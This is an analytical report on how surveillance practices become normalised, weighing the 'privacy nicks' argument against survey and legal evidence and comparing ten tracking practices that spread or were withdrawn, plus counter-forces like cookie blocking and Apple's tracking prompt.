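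Flo stopped sharing users' data soon after a newspaper described the practice, and lawsuits followed. This suggests that many users hadn't objected earlier because they didn't know about it. When Facebook asked people to opt in to facial recognition, more than a third of its daily users did, so some people valued the feature. The users who left cookies on could have had any of the four reasons for not objecting.

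### The "privacy nicks" argument

Hartzog and colleagues explain how acclimation could weaken the law as well as public protest. Their argument has four steps:

1. Small intrusions fall below the level of harm at which American privacy law steps in, so companies and agencies can keep adding them.
2. People who experience these intrusions repeatedly come to expect less privacy.
3. The law uses people's expectations to decide what counts as a violation.
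4. The legal threshold therefore moves, and intrusions that would once have crossed it become acceptable.

They call small intrusions nicks and large ones chops, and compare them by four criteria: how much a technology lowers the cost of watching people, how far it departs from existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers, and how many people it reaches. An intrusion may be a nick if it scores low on any one of these, even if it scores high on the others. The criteria are rules of thumb that nobody has turned into a measurement.

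Clearview AI is the main example of a chop because it scores high on all four criteria. Ring, a doorbell camera maker that Amazon bought in 2018, is harder to classify. Its cameras made it cheap to film a street. They gave power to the police, because Ring had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police and fire departments by early 2021. They also reached many people, with more than 1.4 million sold in 2020. Ring looks like a chop by these three criteria, but Hartzog and colleagues classify it as a nick because it did not shock anyone. People were used to security cameras in banks and shops, and Ring grew over nearly a decade.

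Ring's fast sales growth, which has been cited as evidence that it caused little alarm, only shows what buyers thought. People walking past the door did not buy the camera and could not refuse it.

This reasoning could also be circular. If Ring counts as a nick because people weren't alarmed, it can't also be evidence that nicks don't alarm people. A fair test would classify each new device by cost, power and reach before anyone knew how the public would react.

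Reactions also vary between groups, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that an intrusion that is minor for one person can be serious for another. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023) notes that political dissidents and racial and religious minorities in the United States have long faced disproportionate surveillance. A survey average could therefore show little public objection even if the people who are watched most still object strongly.

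### Why small intrusions escape the law

Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons why American law overlooks nicks. The most important is that courts look for serious harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people suing in federal court must show a concrete harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, even if Congress has explicitly given them a right to sue. Being slightly more exposed than last year is unlikely to qualify.

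Courts also tend to treat exposure as consent. In *California v. Greenwood*, the Supreme Court ruled that people who leave rubbish bags at the kerb cannot expect the contents to stay private, because animals, children and "snoops" can get at them. The third reason is that judges usually consider one act at a time. A single camera may do little harm even if a thousand can follow someone across a city. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* adds that when judges compare a new technology with an older one they have already allowed, they may see only the small difference between them.

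This part of the argument has good support, but it describes a choice American lawmakers made and could change. Illinois's biometric law and California's wiretap law already let people recover money for intrusions that may have caused them no measurable harm.

### Whether repetition leads to approval

The claim that repeated exposure changes people's attitudes is harder to support. Selinger, who wrote "Normalizing Surveillance" with Judy Rhee, argues that results in moral psychology back it up. Hartzog and colleagues summarise that work as suggesting that repetition may lead people to stop thinking about surveillance because it is everywhere, or to see it as acceptable or even desirable.

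The supporting experiments don't directly test why people stop objecting to invasive technology. In studies of the "mere exposure effect", people came to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Other studies found that people are more likely to believe a false statement if they have heard it before. Bear and Knobe's work suggests that a behaviour seems more normal as it becomes more frequent. People also tend to feel better about what they consider normal, so someone who thinks using Facebook is wrong but normal may feel less pressure to leave than someone who thinks it is wrong and unusual.

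A more direct test is whether people approve of a behaviour more when they learn that it is common. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs After Receiving Descriptive Norm* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which a total of 2,671 people read short scenes where someone did something like talk in a library, cheat on a test or steal a colleague's lunch. In five of the studies, participants rated each behaviour on 100-point scales and then answered trivia questions. They then read the scenes again, were told that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scene were doing the same thing, and rated the behaviour again.

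The information changed what participants thought other people believed much more than it changed their own moral judgements. Depending on the study, the two groups' ratings of whether most people would approve moved 24 to 30 points further apart, while their own judgements moved only 1 to 6 points apart. In the pooled results for bad behaviour, learning that it was common had almost no effect on people's own judgements. For harmful acts such as stealing, participants' judgements became slightly harsher even when they heard that most people did these things.

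Deutchman and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lindström and colleagues that suggested a stronger effect. People in that study judged both selfish and generous acts to be more moral when they were common. The difference may depend on the kind of behaviour, because in the newer studies people's own judgements shifted more for conventions, such as speaking quietly in a library, than for harmful acts. If this applies to surveillance, people who see tracking as a matter of etiquette should get used to it more easily than people who see it as harm. None of the experiments tested this, and they measured reactions to a single statement rather than to years of exposure.

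The results also suggest that when a practice is common, people may assume that others approve of it and keep their objections to themselves. Objecting can also damage a person's reputation. Rader (2023) cites research in which people saw encrypting messages as a sign of paranoia. The familiar reply that honest people have "nothing to hide" implies that anyone who wants privacy is guilty of something. A group could therefore fall silent even though most of its members still object. A single public scandal could end this silence by showing the objectors how many of them there are.

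### Surveys before and after a court ruling

If expectations shift easily, a well-publicised change in the law should move them. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested this in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), using *Riley v. California*. On 25 June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in that case that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, surprising and heavily covered in the news.

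The researchers surveyed 700 American adults about two weeks before the ruling, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 two years later. They asked whether an arrested person would reasonably expect the police to carry out each of eight phone searches, such as reading the person's Facebook messages, and whether the police would need a warrant. They converted the answers about expectations to a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning that people expected more privacy.

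The average rose from 2.79 before the ruling to 3.00 a week later, then fell to 2.74 after a year and was 2.78 after two. The share of searches that people thought required a warrant followed the same pattern, rising from 66% to 72% and then returning to 66% and 65%. Only the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling had changed. Their average a week afterwards was 3.19, compared with 2.88 for everyone else. Answers about physical searches, such as opening packages in a car, did not change significantly.

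Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that people's expectations are much more stable than judges and scholars have assumed. That seems right for court rulings, which most people never hear about and many soon forget. Their finding is weaker evidence against the nicks argument, which concerns daily exposure over many years. The ruling they studied also gave people more privacy, and they acknowledge that a ruling in favour of the police would have been a stronger test.

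Some of their other results fit the nicks argument better. They asked whether police use of facial recognition at a public sporting event would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy, and the average answer fell from 2.67 in 2014 to 2.47 in 2016. For remotely switching on a laptop's webcam, it fell from 4.03 to 3.75. But answers about cameras in a public park and about tracking a car by GPS did not change significantly, although both technologies were also familiar. The fall for facial recognition was about as large as the rise after *Riley*, which disappeared within a year, so two years of data cannot establish a lasting trend.

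The surveys also show why short experiments can overstate lasting changes in opinion. At the end of each later survey, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and repeated the phone questions. Among people who had not heard of the ruling, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the change that a week of national news coverage had produced. Deutchman and colleagues also measured opinions immediately after giving people new information, so the large changes they found might not last.

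### Evidence for resignation

*The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example through privacy policies that are hard to understand. In an earlier survey of 1,506 American internet users, *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

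This is better evidence of resignation than a low number of complaints, because it separately measures what people want and what they think is possible. It is still a rough measure, since someone could agree with both statements without caring much about either. A single survey also cannot show that people used to protest and then gave up.

Dencik and Cable found a similar attitude towards government surveillance in Britain after 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. In *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017), they report that people were uneasy about the collection of their data but resigned to it. They call this condition "surveillance realism", in which surveillance has become so normal that people struggle to imagine an alternative. They interpret the muted public response to the leaks as resignation rather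 than consent. Ignorance cannot fully explain it, because the leaks were front-page news.

Hartzog and colleagues sometimes treat acclimation and resignation as parts of one process, writing that "with acclimation comes resignation". They describe research suggesting that people who feel stuck with Facebook may persuade themselves that privacy is dead or overrated, because believing this is more comfortable than using a service they disapprove of. Someone who starts out resigned to the service could therefore come to approve of it.

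A forecaster should distinguish resignation from acclimation for as long as the evidence allows. Resigned people, unlike acclimated people, are potential supporters of a ban or a new setting, and they may act as soon as one is available. A company that relies on resignation is therefore in a weaker position than it looks from its complaint figures.

### Whether the law follows expectations

The claim that the law takes its standard from people's expectations refers mainly to a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Under it, police conduct a search, and so usually need a warrant, when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to accept as reasonable. Courts have since used similar wording in other areas of privacy law.

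Judges rarely find out what people expect. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) examined how lawyers present research on these expectations and how judges respond, and found that few courts have embraced it. Judges' guesses may match public opinion only loosely, though judges use the same phones and doorbells as everyone else and could also get used to invasive practices.

The Supreme Court has also said that judges need not always rely on the privacy people actually expect. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it imagined the government announcing on national television that officers could enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said judges should ask what privacy people ought to have. Nicks involve no such announcement, so a court may not notice that anything has conditioned people's expectations.

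The threshold has moved in both directions. *Riley* strengthened protection for phones when almost everyone already carried one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court extended protection to the location records that phone companies keep. In the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view, courts tend to tighten the rules when technology gives the police more power. Hartzog and colleagues reply that these rulings address large intrusions while smaller ones continue.

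The best legal evidence for their argument is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police had pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to check whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Court ruled that this was a search, partly because the device was not "in general public use". Justice Stevens pointed out in his dissent that this protection would disappear once enough people owned the device, although the threat to privacy would by then be greater. Under that rule, people can lose their legal protection just because a technology sells well, whether they approve of it, are resigned to it or have never heard of it.

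The word "expect" adds to the problem because it can refer to a prediction or to a right. Hartzog and colleagues cite Winston Smith, who keeps a secret diary in George Orwell's novel *1984*. He predicts that the police will find it, but he can still reasonably want it to be private. A court that treats his prediction as the standard for his privacy would count resignation as consent. Surveys that ask what people "reasonably expect" have the same weakness.

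### The slippery slope

Critics can object that this is a slippery-slope argument, a prediction that a minor change will lead to disaster, with no explanation of why nobody would stop along the way. A town that accepts doorbell cameras can still refuse facial recognition. Hartzog and colleagues agree that such arguments are often bad. They say anyone making a good one must show what pushes people down the slope and why nothing is likely to stop them in time.

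One of their answers comes from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who described how an early decision can make a later one cheaper. Suppose a town is voting on street cameras:

- 35% of voters want cameras with facial recognition, and would accept ordinary cameras for now
- 25% want ordinary cameras but oppose facial recognition
- 20% think a camera network costs too much, but would accept facial recognition if it were cheap
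- 20% oppose both.

Ordinary cameras win with 60% of the vote. Some years later, the town can add facial recognition for very little because it already owns the cameras. The first and third groups vote for it, and it passes with 55%. If the town had never bought cameras, facial recognition would have required a new network and received only 35%. Nobody changed their mind, but the voters who wanted cameras without facial recognition helped bring it about.

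This makes the slippery slope more plausible because it doesn't depend on people getting used to the technology. It also suggests that a ban on facial recognition would have had its best chance when the town bought the cameras, because 45% of voters opposed the technology on principle and another 20% still objected to the cost.

Hartzog and colleagues go too far when they call the loss of privacy "inevitable" unless the law deals with "nicks", their term for small privacy intrusions. Elsewhere in the article, they say that slippery-slope claims are about likely outcomes, which people can prevent. San Francisco has kept its 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies, even though security cameras and phones that unlock with a face are common in the United States.

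The evidence is therefore strongest for the legal and economic parts of their argument. Court decisions show that American law often overlooks small intrusions, and *Kyllo* directly links a technology's spread to a loss of protection. The claim that exposure makes people approve of surveillance still rests mainly on analogy with experiments about other subjects. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal studies would follow the same people for years, but argue that lawmakers who wait for the results may act too late. That is a reasonable case for acting early, but it isn't evidence that acclimation explains why people stayed silent in the past.

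Smart glasses offer a partial test. In 2013, people ridiculed Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, and were angry about privacy. Hartzog and colleagues saw the more enthusiastic reception of later smart glasses as a sign that norms had shifted. The sales of Meta's camera glasses since then fit their view, but people immediately opposed the plan to add facial recognition to them. Many people had accepted a camera on a stranger's face, but others still objected when the camera might also identify them.

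## Early signals: what separated practices that spread from those withdrawn

Third-party cookies, tracking pixels, police facial recognition and dark patterns have all outlasted the objections to them, and all four reach people who did not choose them. These four successes don't show that a contested practice will spread if it is on by default, because the practices that failed may have been on by default just as often.

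Studying only the practices that spread can't show which features predict success, because there are no failures to compare them with. Suppose nine out of ten practices that spread were on by default. That would help predict whether a practice spreads if only three out of ten failures were on by default, but not if nine out of ten were. Facial recognition in consumer products is the only case of withdrawal so far, and five more make a comparison possible.

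### Five practices that companies withdrew or reworked

Facebook launched Beacon in November 2007 to tell people's friends what they did on other websites. More than 40 sites signed up, including eBay, Blockbuster and *The New York Times*, according to International Business Times' *Facebook's Mea Culpa in Light of Ad Fiasco*. Beacon was on by default, and in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) Mark Zuckerberg admitted that it shared people's activity if they forgot to decline. Users could see the posts, but they couldn't see that Facebook still collected the data when they declined to publish it. Security researchers discovered this, as InternetNews' *Facebook Apologizes For Beacon Blunders* reported. No business depended on a feature a few weeks old, no rule dealt with it specifically, and no regulator had penalised Facebook for it. Within about a month Facebook made Beacon opt-in, and on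 5 December it let users turn it off completely. It closed Beacon in 2009 while settling a lawsuit. The hidden data collection survived in another form in the Meta Pixel, which also reports what people do on other companies' sites, though to Meta and not to their friends.

Phorm sold internet providers a system that inspected customers' web traffic to choose advertisements for them. The Register, which exposed the British provider BT's trials of the system, reported that BT tried it on tens of thousands of customers without their consent in 2006 and 2007 (*UK gets final warning over Phorm trials*, 2009). Customers were included by default and had no way of knowing. Phorm depended on the practice, but the providers did not, since TalkTalk and Virgin Media had also worked with Phorm and never put its system into use (ISPreview, *European Commission takes UK to court over Phorm and ISP internet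 privacy*, 2010). Britain already had a law against interception, but nobody enforced it against the companies. The privacy regulator had considered the technology legal (5RB, *EC challenge over internet privacy*), and prosecutors declined to bring charges because they found no bad faith and no harm (IAPP, *UK—No prosecution for BT and Phorm; Home Office proposes RIPA amendments*, 2011). By October 2009 the public reaction had driven Phorm out of the UK, and BT had said it would not use the system (Pinsent Masons). The European Commission took legal action against the British government, then closed the case in January 2012 after Britain changed its law (WiredGov, *Digital Agenda*, 2012) to prohibit such interception without explicit consent (MrWeb). Phorm looked for customers abroad and ceased trading in 2016.

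Google sold Glass to developers from 2013 and to the American public from 2014, for $1,500. Buyers chose to wear it, but people in front of the camera had no setting to change, although they could see the device on the wearer's face. No large business depended on Glass, and no specific rule or outside enforcer made Google withdraw it. In January 2015 Google ended consumer sales and announced that Glass was "graduating" from its research lab into a separate division (CBS News, *Google ends its Google Glass Explorers program*). The blogger Gruber (2015) suggested that Glass had really failed. Google went on to develop Glass for workplaces with partners such as Boeing and DHL (X, *Google Glass*), and stopped selling that version in March 2023 (PC Gamer, *Google officially discontinues the last of its Glass headsets*). On 12 November 2026 Google returned to the consumer market, opening pre-orders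 for a range of glasses with its AI assistant, Gemini, and a 12-megapixel camera, compared with 5 megapixels on the original Glass (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). They go on sale on 10 December from $395, just over a quarter of the original price (Mehta, 2026, *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*).

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The checks would have applied by default to people who stored their photos there. Users would not have seen the checks happen, but they knew about the plan from the announcement. Apple's income did not depend on it. No American law required such checks, as a federal judge observed in July 2026 when she dismissed a lawsuit over Apple's failure to stop such images from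 spreading (BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026)). No enforcer had penalised Apple for the plan either. Apple put it on hold after widespread criticism, then confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts. A child safety campaigner complained that Apple had "paused, and then quietly killed" the plan. Apple (2023) replied that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple has not revived the plan, but in February 2026 the West Virginia Attorney General sued it for failing to detect and report these images.

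On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, which regularly saves pictures of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. It was originally going to be on by default, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss, though users would have seen an icon when it was saving pictures. No rule dealt with Recall specifically, and no outside body had penalised Microsoft before it changed course. After security researchers criticised the design, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and then, on 13 June, limited it to volunteer testers, which its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) called "adjusting the release model". Testers received the opt-in version that November (Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024)), and the general release followed in April 2025. Little income seems to depend on Recall, because AI features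 had not increased sales of new PCs by early 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Unnamed sources told Windows Central that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and wanted to rework it (*You won*). By October, Microsoft was testing Context Vault, a separate app that takes no automatic screenshots and holds only what users add (TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*).

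### The ten cases side by side

In the table, a practice counts as having spread if companies or agencies still used it widely, in roughly its original form, at the end of 2026. Police facial recognition qualifies because its use has grown despite local bans. Facebook's photo tagging and Meta's NameTag share a row.

| Practice | Default at the start | Could people notice? | Who depended on it? | Earlier rule? | Outside enforcer | Retreat |
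|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | | | | | | |
| Third-party cookies | On | Hardly | Advertising networks by 1997 | A standard that browser makers ignored | None over browser makers | Google abandoned its phase-out |
| Tracking pixels | On | No | Advertising networks and email marketers by 1999 | A wiretap law, unused against trackers until about 2021 | Weak until the lawsuits | New name, same practice |
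| Police facial recognition | On for anyone in a database or in view | Rarely | Hundreds of American agencies by 2020 | Mostly none in the US | Courts, in part | Bans and pauses, some reversed |
| Dark patterns | On in many designs | Partly | Subscription businesses | General laws against deception | Regulators, in a few large cases | Companies dropped particular designs |
| **Withdrawn or reworked** | | | | | | |
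| Consumer facial recognition | On for tagging | Tagging yes, NameTag no | Nobody | Illinois law of 2008 | Strong in Illinois and Texas | Tagging ended in 2021, NameTag code removed in 2026 |
| Beacon | On | Mostly | Nobody | None specific to it | None before the retreat | Opt-in within weeks, closed in 2009 |
| Phorm | On | No | Phorm, but not the providers | Interception law | None willing to act against it | Left Britain by 2009 |
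| Google Glass | On for bystanders | Yes | Nobody | None specific to it | None | Consumer sales ended in 2015, new glasses in 2026 |
| Apple's photo scanning | On for iCloud photos | Yes, from the announcement | Nobody | None requiring it | None against it | Paused in 2021, dropped by 2022 |
| Microsoft Recall | On, as announced | Yes | Nobody | None specific to it | None before the retreat | Postponed in 2024, opt-in since |

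The counts below come from these answers, plus what the case histories show about protest. A mixed answer counts as a no.

| Feature | Spread (of 4) | Withdrawn or reworked (of 6) | Value as an early signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default at the start | 4 | 6 | None |
| Hidden from those affected | 3 | 1 | Moderate |
| Income or work depended on it before anyone enforced a rule | 4 | 0 | Strongest of the six |
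| No outside enforcer able and willing to act | 2 | 5 | None by itself |
| Retreat worded as a pause | 1 | 3 | Weak |
| Loud public protest | 2 | 6 | Weak |

### What each signal is worth

The starting default does not distinguish the practices that spread from those withdrawn, because all ten were on by default for at least some of the people affected. Defaults still matter because they determine how many people a practice reaches, and companies often retreated by changing them. Facebook made Beacon opt-in within weeks, Microsoft did the same to Recall before releasing it, and BT asked permission in its later Phorm trials. A forecaster should therefore watch whether the default survives the first serious objection. This signal comes later than the original setting, but it can still come well before the outcome. Facebook changed Beacon's default almost two years before closing it.

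Whether a practice was hidden separates the groups better. People who can see a practice can complain while it is still new, and companies quickly reversed three of the most visible ones. Beacon lasted about a month in its original form, Apple paused its plan after about a month, and Microsoft held Recall back after 24 days. Beacon's visible posts are gone, but its hidden collection of data from other sites has become routine through the pixel. The comparison is imperfect, because telling someone's friends about a purchase can embarrass them in a way that telling an advertiser doesn't. Phorm is the exception among the withdrawn practices because it began hidden, though only until *The Register* named the companies involved. Flo's data sharing similarly stayed hidden until a newspaper named the app.

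Dependence most clearly separates the practices that spread from those that were withdrawn. Businesses or agencies had come to rely on all four practices that spread before anyone enforced a rule against them. In the other six cases, the companies that could have kept the practice going had little to lose by stopping. Phorm depended on intercepting traffic, but it needed internet providers to do it, and they could earn money without Phorm.

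A practice that lasts has more time to attract dependents, so dependence may be a result of spreading and not a cause. Facebook's photo tagging is some evidence against this, because it was popular and ran for about eleven years, yet Facebook could still shut it down without damaging its main business. Advertising networks, by contrast, relied on cookies within two and a half years, so time alone doesn't seem to create dependence. It still matters when dependence is assessed, and a forecaster should ask whose income would fall if the practice stopped now, not whose income might depend on it if it succeeds.

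The withdrawn practices lacked an outside enforcer more often than those that spread, contrary to what one might expect. This does not show that enforcement helps a practice spread, because five of the six companies or partnerships withdrew while they had little to lose by it, and nobody had to force them. An enforcer may matter much more once people depend on a practice, but none of the withdrawn practices had reached that point, so these cases cannot test this possibility. An earlier rule that could have applied was no better a guide to which practices would be withdrawn. Three of the four that spread had one, compared with two of the six that companies withdrew.

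Whether a company calls its retreat a pause is also a weak predictor of whether the practice will return. Google promised future versions of Glass and Microsoft promised a later release of Recall, and both products came back. But Apple never resumed its paused plan to scan iCloud photos for child abuse images, and Amazon has kept its suspension of police use of Rekognition beyond the original one year. Retreats that sound final can also be undone, as when New Orleans reversed its ban on police facial recognition within two years.

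What a company gives up may be more informative than how it describes the decision. Google moved the Glass team into a new division, which kept together the people who could build another version. Apple, by contrast, announced end-to-end encryption for more of its users' iCloud data the same day its scanning plan was reported dead. This encryption prevents Apple from reading the stored files, which would have made the server side of the plan impossible, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead*. Apple could still revive the plan, but it would have to weaken a protection it had advertised.

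### Why loud protest predicts little

All six withdrawn practices met loud protest, but so did third-party cookies and police facial recognition, which spread. Facebook withdrew Beacon after protests but kept News Feed, a running list of friends' activity. NetFamilyNews' *Facebook apologizes about ads* reports that users protested against News Feed a year before Beacon, and that Facebook changed it in response. News Feed later became the centre of the product.

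The size of a protest doesn't help much either in predicting whether a practice will be withdrawn. Fortune's *About Facebook* (2007) counted 68,000 members in the main group protesting against Beacon, or about one in 840 of Facebook's 57 million users. *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* (Boulton, 2007) reports that Facebook had already switched Beacon to opt-in by then, after more than 50,000 people signed a petition. If so few people were enough to change Beacon, it was probably because the change cost Facebook little.

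Smart glasses show the opposite pattern. *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* (Schoon, 2026) describes a near-constant backlash against Meta's glasses alongside growing sales. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that shipments of AI glasses in the first half of 2026 were 263% higher than a year earlier. Meta made 94% of the glasses without a display, which were 96% of all shipments. As with Ring's doorbell cameras, the buyers and the objectors are often different people. *Google knows AI glasses won't take off without trust* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Google called privacy and trust the biggest hurdles for AI glasses. Google responded by adding protection against tampering and going ahead with the product.

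This list also exaggerates the link between protest and withdrawal, because people remember Beacon and Glass for the arguments about them. A company that quietly drops a practice because it doesn't work or doesn't sell may leave no public record. For example, Meta's decision not to put facial recognition in its first camera glasses became known only years later. A fuller list would probably include many withdrawals without any protest.

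### How the comparison can go wrong

Anyone who codes these cases already knows how they ended, and that can influence even the choice of definitions. For example, if the question is whether dependence came before a rule *existed*, only cookies and police facial recognition clearly qualify, because wiretap and deception laws were older than pixels and dark patterns. If the question is whether dependence came before anyone *enforced* a rule, all four qualify. The second definition is reasonable, because a law that nobody applies doesn't stop a business from growing, but it also makes the result look best. A fairer test would fix the definitions first and give documents from the time to people who don't know what happened next. That is hardly possible for Google Glass, whose outcome is well known, but it could work for obscure products or for practices whose outcome is still open.

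Ten cases are also very few. If dependence had nothing to do with the outcome and four of the ten practices happened to have it, the chance that they would be exactly the four that spread is 1 in 210, or about 0.5%. Under the stricter definition, only two practices have it, and the chance that both would be among the four that spread is 6 in 45, or about 13%, so that result could easily be luck. Trying several features makes a chance match more likely. With six unrelated features, each with a 13% chance of producing a split that good, the chance that at least one would do so is about 57%.

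The cases aren't independent, though those calculations treat them as if they were. Many tracking pixels work by setting and reading cookies, so the two practices spread partly for the same reasons. Facebook, now Meta, ran Beacon, photo tagging and one of the most common pixels, and it could learn from each dispute how to handle the next. Google developed both Glass and the browser that kept third-party cookies. If cookies and pixels were counted as one case, and Beacon and photo tagging as another, only eight cases would remain.

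Which group a practice belongs to also depends on when the table is made. At the end of 2020, Google had promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, and Facebook was still running photo tagging. A researcher working then might have listed cookies as on their way out and tagging as having spread, the reverse of where they are now. Glass looked like a failed consumer product in 2015 and a tool for factory workers in 2019. If the new glasses sell well, it may soon make more sense to count Glass as an early version of a practice that spread. Hidden practices currently make up three of the four that spread and one of the six that were withdrawn. Moving Glass would change those counts to three of five and one of five, a noticeably weaker split.

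Judging every practice at the same point, say five years after the first public objections, would stop researchers from picking the date that suits their theory. It would also leave some cases without an outcome, because Recall won't reach that point until 2029 and NameTag won't until 2031.

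## Which counter-forces changed practice

Companies could give up most of the practices they withdrew with little loss to their business, so those cases don't show what can stop a practice that businesses depend on. Web tracking is a better test because browser makers, Apple and legislators in Europe and California all tried to restrict it after advertising companies had built businesses on it. Each was a counter-force, meaning an actor, rule or technology that makes a practice harder or more expensive to continue. A counter-force has worked if the practice became rarer or less harmful. If companies continued it by other means, the practice has only changed form.

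### Browsers that block third-party cookies

Safari began restricting cookies from likely trackers in 2017 and has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020, with a few exceptions. Firefox turned on tracking protection in 2019. Since 2021 it has also stored third-party cookies separately for each site.

Trackers found other ways to follow people, as Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026), a review of 255 research papers. The most common is the first-party cookie. When a site includes another company's script, the browser runs it as part of the site, so the script can store cookies in the site's name. Nearly 90% of websites now have tracking cookies of this kind, and outside companies' scripts set 96% of those cookies.

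Each site has its own first-party cookies, so a tracker needs a way to connect them. An advertising link can carry an identifier in the address it opens, which a script on the next page reads. More than 70% of sites share data through links like this. A site owner can also point an address such as metrics.news.com at a tracker's server, and the browser will treat that server as part of news.com. Researchers found this setup on about one in ten of the 10,000 most popular sites. A site can also collect the data itself and pass it on from its own server, where browsers can't detect or block the transfer. Google, Meta and TikTok offer tools for this.

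Safari has closed some of these routes. It limits first-party cookies set by scripts to seven days, or to 24 hours if the person arrived through a link carrying an identifier. Chrome, Firefox and Edge set no such limit by default.

Blocking third-party cookies made tracking harder, but much of it continued in other forms. The blocks ended the easiest kind of tracking, which needed only an image on each site. Trackers that switched to disguised addresses or server transfers need the site owner's cooperation. Vekaria and colleagues conclude that browsing with third-party cookies turned off is now largely indistinguishable from browsing before the blocks, but their figures count the sites that use each method, not how often it recognises the same person.

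### Apple's tracking prompt

On 26 April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, tracking was on unless the user turned it off. Users can also stop all apps from asking.

In the second quarter of 2025, 35% of the people who saw Apple's prompt agreed to tracking, up from 34% two years earlier, according to Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates*. The rate ranged from 27% in Australia to 50% in Brazil, and from 14% for education apps to 50% for sports games. AppsFlyer reported higher rates of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. Both companies sell measurement services to advertisers, and Adjust's data comes from that business. Adjust's figure leaves out people who had stopped apps from asking, so the share of all iPhone users who allow tracking is probably lower.

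In 2001, web users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. About two-thirds of the people in Adjust's data refused tracking when refusing took one tap. The figures come from different devices and decades, and the earlier one includes cookies people needed for shopping. Even so, the gap suggests that many people had been resigned to tracking or unaware of it, since it is hard to explain if most had approved.

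Advertising companies had long warned that restricting tracking would damage free services. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing apps in Apple's store with similar apps on Google Play over eighteen months around the framework's introduction. The number of new iPhone apps dropped sharply but recovered within weeks. Developers used slightly less advertising software and slightly more payment software, but the researchers considered these shifts too small to matter economically.

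The damage may have been so small because apps could earn enough without tracking, or because they kept tracking people in ways that the prompt didn't prevent. Cheyre and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation, and they had no data on developers' profits or advertising income. The prompt clearly changed what apps could do with Apple's advertising identifier, but its effect on tracking as a whole is less certain.

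### Whether gatekeepers favour themselves

Apple also sells advertising, and its rivals complained that it didn't follow the rules it set for them. Germany's competition regulator, the Federal Cartel Office, began investigating in 2022. It found that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than other developers could use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026).

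In August 2026 the regulator closed the case by making Apple's promises legally binding. Apple will redesign the prompt in Germany and several other European countries and remove the word "tracking" from it, as Rechsteiner reports in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* (2026). Apple still maintains that its original rules were lawful.

Advertising companies and newspaper publishers had objected to Apple's tracking prompt for years. Dachwitz (2026) expects the new version to be longer and more complicated (*Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*). Reuter (2026) argues that the regulator is forcing Apple to manipulate its users (*Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*).

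The complaint about unequal treatment seems fair, but Apple could have addressed it without a milder warning by showing the same blunt one in its own apps. As with Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, competition law protected the companies that wanted the data, and users' privacy was a secondary concern. A gatekeeper can change a default for millions of people overnight, but its rivals may have legal grounds to get the change weakened.

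### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent every site a request not to track the user. Sites had almost no legal duty to comply, and most advertisers ignored it, according to HTTP Archive. In 2025 about 43% of the 10,000 most popular sites still had code that checked for the signal, but this is little evidence of how they behave, since a site can read the request and track the user anyway. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians* attributes Do Not Track's failure to the lack of enforcement.

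Global Privacy Control works almost the same way, but it sends sites a request not to sell or share the user's data, which the California Consumer Privacy Act makes binding. The law covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, trade the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their income from selling such data. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) estimates that raising the data threshold from 50,000 people to 100,000 removed roughly 24% of companies from the law's reach.

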